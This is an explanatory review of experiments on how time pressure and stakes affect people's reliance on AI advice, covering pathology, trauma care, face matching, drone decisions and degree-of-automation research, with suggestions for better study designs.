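In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and the rules linking symptoms to medicines, so participants needed no medical knowledge. The best medicine scored one point and an acceptable one scored half a point. The AI recommended a medicine and gave a short reason. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable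 one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer that allowed 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red at zero, though they could still answer after that, while others saw no timer. The advice appeared either with the puzzle or after the participant had given a first answer. Over-reliance here means the share of wrong or merely acceptable recommendations that participants followed.

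| Advice | Seconds per puzzle, without → with timer | Score | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% | |
| With the puzzle | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| After a first answer | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

The timer clearly increased over-reliance when the advice came with the puzzle. But it also made the advice more valuable, raising the gain in score from 11 points to 23. At these speeds, people with a timer and immediate advice would score about 65 points an hour, compared with 36 for those with the same advice and no timer. They would also lose about 23 points an hour through mistakes instead of 11. The higher score is worth the extra mistakes if they do little harm, but not if each one harms a patient.

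An earlier experiment with 159 people had a less clear result. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer, and over-reliance on immediate advice rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be chance. One likely reason is that people kept up their speed after the timer disappeared. Staff in a busy office may also keep rushing when the work slows down.

Swaroop and colleagues also split participants in half by how often they over-relied on the AI. The half who over-relied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without advice, while the other half never clearly beat both. This comparison is partly circular, since following bad advice lowers the score. But the pattern mostly held when the researchers sorted people by over-reliance in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten. Personality questionnaires predicted hardly any of the difference.

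On hard puzzles with the timer, over-reliers scored 55% when the advice came immediately and 70% when they had to give their own answer first. The other participants did about equally well either way and were faster with immediate advice. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that software could track how someone uses advice and delay it only for those who tend to copy it.

### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

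For *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test a sample with too few tumour cells for the test to detect a mutation.

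AI advice reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, but a lower average error does not always mean better decisions. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, and 38 of these changes were for the worse and 29 for the better.

Correct judgements became wrong 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without, or in about 7% of estimates in each condition. These errors averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because with 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied by about 20 points, a gap of eight could easily be chance.

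Better evidence comes from how far participants moved towards the AI on all the images:

*reliance = distance moved from the first estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's estimate)*

Someone who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. At those averages, the final answer in this example would be 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it. If the true figure is 20%, both answers are on the wrong side of the decision threshold, so reliance can increase without producing more wrong decisions.

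An earlier report on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), put reliance in the 38 spoiled cases at 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. Even if the AI's estimate was 50 points from the participant's first estimate, that increase would move the answer by only 3.5 points, less than half of the gap in errors.

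The experiment also lacked a group that repeated the task without AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and some of the 38 might have given a different estimate after two weeks even without AI. Rosbach and colleagues add that in practice pathologists feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown on each one.

### Trauma teams and advice that comes last

Doctors treating an injured child often have to act before they have all the information. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 trauma clinicians 12 simulated cases. The clinicians heard a report of about 90 seconds on each case, then had 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a simulated AI system summarised the findings. In others it also made recommendations at the end of the report, and 75%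 of these recommendations were correct.

Clinicians were right about 56% of the time without AI and about 65% of the time with recommendations, a significant improvement. The summary alone made no clear difference. But in about a third of the decisions with recommendations, the clinician had answered and moved on before the advice appeared.

Clinicians saw 71 wrong recommendations and switched from a right answer to a wrong one only twice. They ignored good advice more often. In 51 decisions, they kept a wrong answer after seeing a correct recommendation, and in only 15 did they correct it. Every case had a time limit, so the experiment can't show whether the clinicians would have used the advice better with more time.

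### Faces, luggage and drone strikes

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 online participants saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could then change their own answers. They changed 17.7% of their answers after viewing the faces for two seconds and 14.8% after ten. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors after the shorter view, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

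With the system's help, people's accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, but the system alone was right on about 92% of pairs. Human review here fails the value test at every speed, because people overturned many correct answers. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, an experiment on X-ray screening, found slightly lower accuracy with an automated aid (86.3%) than without one (88.3%). Time pressure made a larger difference, reducing accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mainly because screeners missed more targets.

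*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 Belgian cadets and officers played drone operators. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. The right choice was clear in some scenarios, but in others an attack would endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could endanger allied troops.

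Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly didn't and 60% of the difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues expected the shorter limit to increase over-reliance, but the type of scenario is the only factor they report as affecting the number of attacks. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants' average feeling of responsibility fell from 75 to 69 with AI advice, and from 73 to 71 with the shorter limit.

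Salatino and colleagues see the second drop as support for their prediction, but the support is weak. People may feel less responsible for a rushed decision even when they haven't followed the AI, and the researchers don't report how often participants accepted wrong advice. They also cite a more direct test by Tatasciore and Loft, in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

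### Why stakes and deadlines differ

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) separated short deadlines from high stakes, which people often both call "pressure". The study asked 302 online workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task that people do barely better than chance. Participants answered, saw the AI's verdict and answered again. The AI's verdict was correct for half of the reviews they saw.

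All participants worked under three conditions. In the basic one, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. In another, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one, and in the third they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on the first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, with little effect on accuracy. The time limit made them less accurate, and they took 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 in the basic condition. They rushed even though their usual pace would have been just about fast enough. A visible deadline can therefore do harm even when the time test leaves people enough time.

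Haduong and Smith attribute the lower accuracy to heavier reliance on the AI, and one participant admitted to accepting its answers when the timer was running. But when the AI's verdict came with an explanation, people under the time limit made less use of correct advice and also resisted wrong advice less. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad, not just more reliant on the AI, though neither change was statistically clear.

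*Raising the Stakes* (2025) also found that people took longer when more depended on the answer. They still tended to follow wrong advice more often, though this difference was not significant. Taking more care does not always mean checking the AI's advice more closely.

An experiment that raised the stakes and shortened the deadline together could find no effect because the two cancelled each other out. High stakes and short deadlines also call for different remedies. In the value test, higher stakes increase the loss per error and so justify more review, whereas a short deadline may make review impossible. A judge sentencing a defendant has high stakes and plenty of time. An emergency doctor threatened with a penalty for mistakes has a reason to slow down but no time to do so.

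### Why the results conflict

The clearest increase in over-reliance comes from the experiment that gave different people different time conditions.

| Experiment | Time limit | Same people with and without pressure? | Acceptance of wrong advice under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, 316 people | 60 seconds, not enforced | No | Higher when advice came with the puzzle |
| Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people | 60 seconds, not enforced | Yes | No clear change |
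| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds | Yes | Same frequency, perhaps larger errors |
| Hua and colleagues | 2, 5 or 10 seconds to look | Yes | No clear change |
| Haduong and Smith | 30 seconds to earn the bonus | Yes | Higher with explanations, but not clearly |

If people who have worked against a clock keep hurrying afterwards, experiments that test the same people with and without time pressure will underestimate its effect. This may explain some of the weak results, though the experiments differ in many other ways.

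The timing of the advice probably matters too. Mastrianni and colleagues compare two earlier experiments with apparently opposite results. Rastogi and colleagues showed participants the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed it after participants had given a first answer, and those with more time were more likely to accept it. In both experiments, people in a hurry stayed closer to whichever came first, the AI's prediction or their own answer. A short deadline may therefore make people copy advice that arrives early and ignore advice that arrives late, as many of the trauma clinicians did.

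### When more automation makes failures worse

These experiments all left the final decision to a person. Other research examines what happens when a machine takes over more of the work and then fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the "degree of automation" (DOA), which rises when a machine does more of one function or takes on a later one, such as selecting an action as well as analysing information. They use the term "lumberjack effect", from the idea that taller trees fall further, to describe the larger drop in performance when a more automated system fails.

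The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and correlated this ranking with the ranking of people's results. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means they are opposite.

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | −0.34 |
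| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | −0.24 |

More automation thus improved performance in routine work but worsened it after a failure. The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments that compared a machine that only analysed information with one that also selected the action. In those experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six seem to have measured that performance.

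Rankings also show only the direction of an effect. To judge whether faster routine work outweighs an occasional bad failure, a designer needs to know how much time the machine saves, how much harm a failure does, and how often the machine fails.

Most of the 18 experiments used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested the theory with expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment was not a proper test. Balfe also studied experts in a realistic simulation and reports in *Impact of Automation* that the results confirmed some of the laboratory findings. The trade-off is a reasonable warning for designers, but its size in skilled work is unknown.

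### From online workers to trained staff

Experts are probably harder to mislead than people solving alien puzzles, because they can compare the advice with what they already know. Among the pathology staff, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. The difference between the lowest and highest bands was therefore about three times the effect of the countdown, although only two participants had under five years' experience. Even so, the group as a whole moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate.

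Unlike the participants in these experiments, trained staff use the same system for months, and it is usually wrong far less often than an experimental AI that errs in a quarter or half of cases. So they may trust it more and get less practice at catching its mistakes. The finding that a deadline can increase reliance probably applies to them too, but the percentages do not.

Results for current language models are even harder to predict, because none of these experiments used one as the adviser. Haduong and Smith used ChatGPT only to explain a simpler program's verdicts, and it could justify either answer to the same review. These explanations slightly improved accuracy. They also helped people make better use of the advice, but that benefit disappeared under time pressure. A language model's advice also takes time to read. At 240 words a minute, reading a 100-word answer takes 25 seconds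 of a 30-second limit.

A better experiment would randomly assign professionals to work with or without a deadline, and to see the AI's advice before or after giving their own first answer. Some should work without AI, to show how often people change their minds anyway. The deadline should come from a queue of cases, and the researchers should vary how serious a mistake would be independently of the deadline.

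The main obstacle is that a good AI system makes few mistakes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the acceptance of wrong advice, an experiment needs about 350 pieces of wrong advice in each group. If the system is right 95% of the time, each group needs 7,000 cases, or 70 professionals with 100 cases each, and more if each person's answers tend to be alike. Rosbach and colleagues had 560 assisted estimates in total. Employers could collect enough cases over several months by planting known errors in routine work, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for AI agents, provided someone removes each error before it can do harm.
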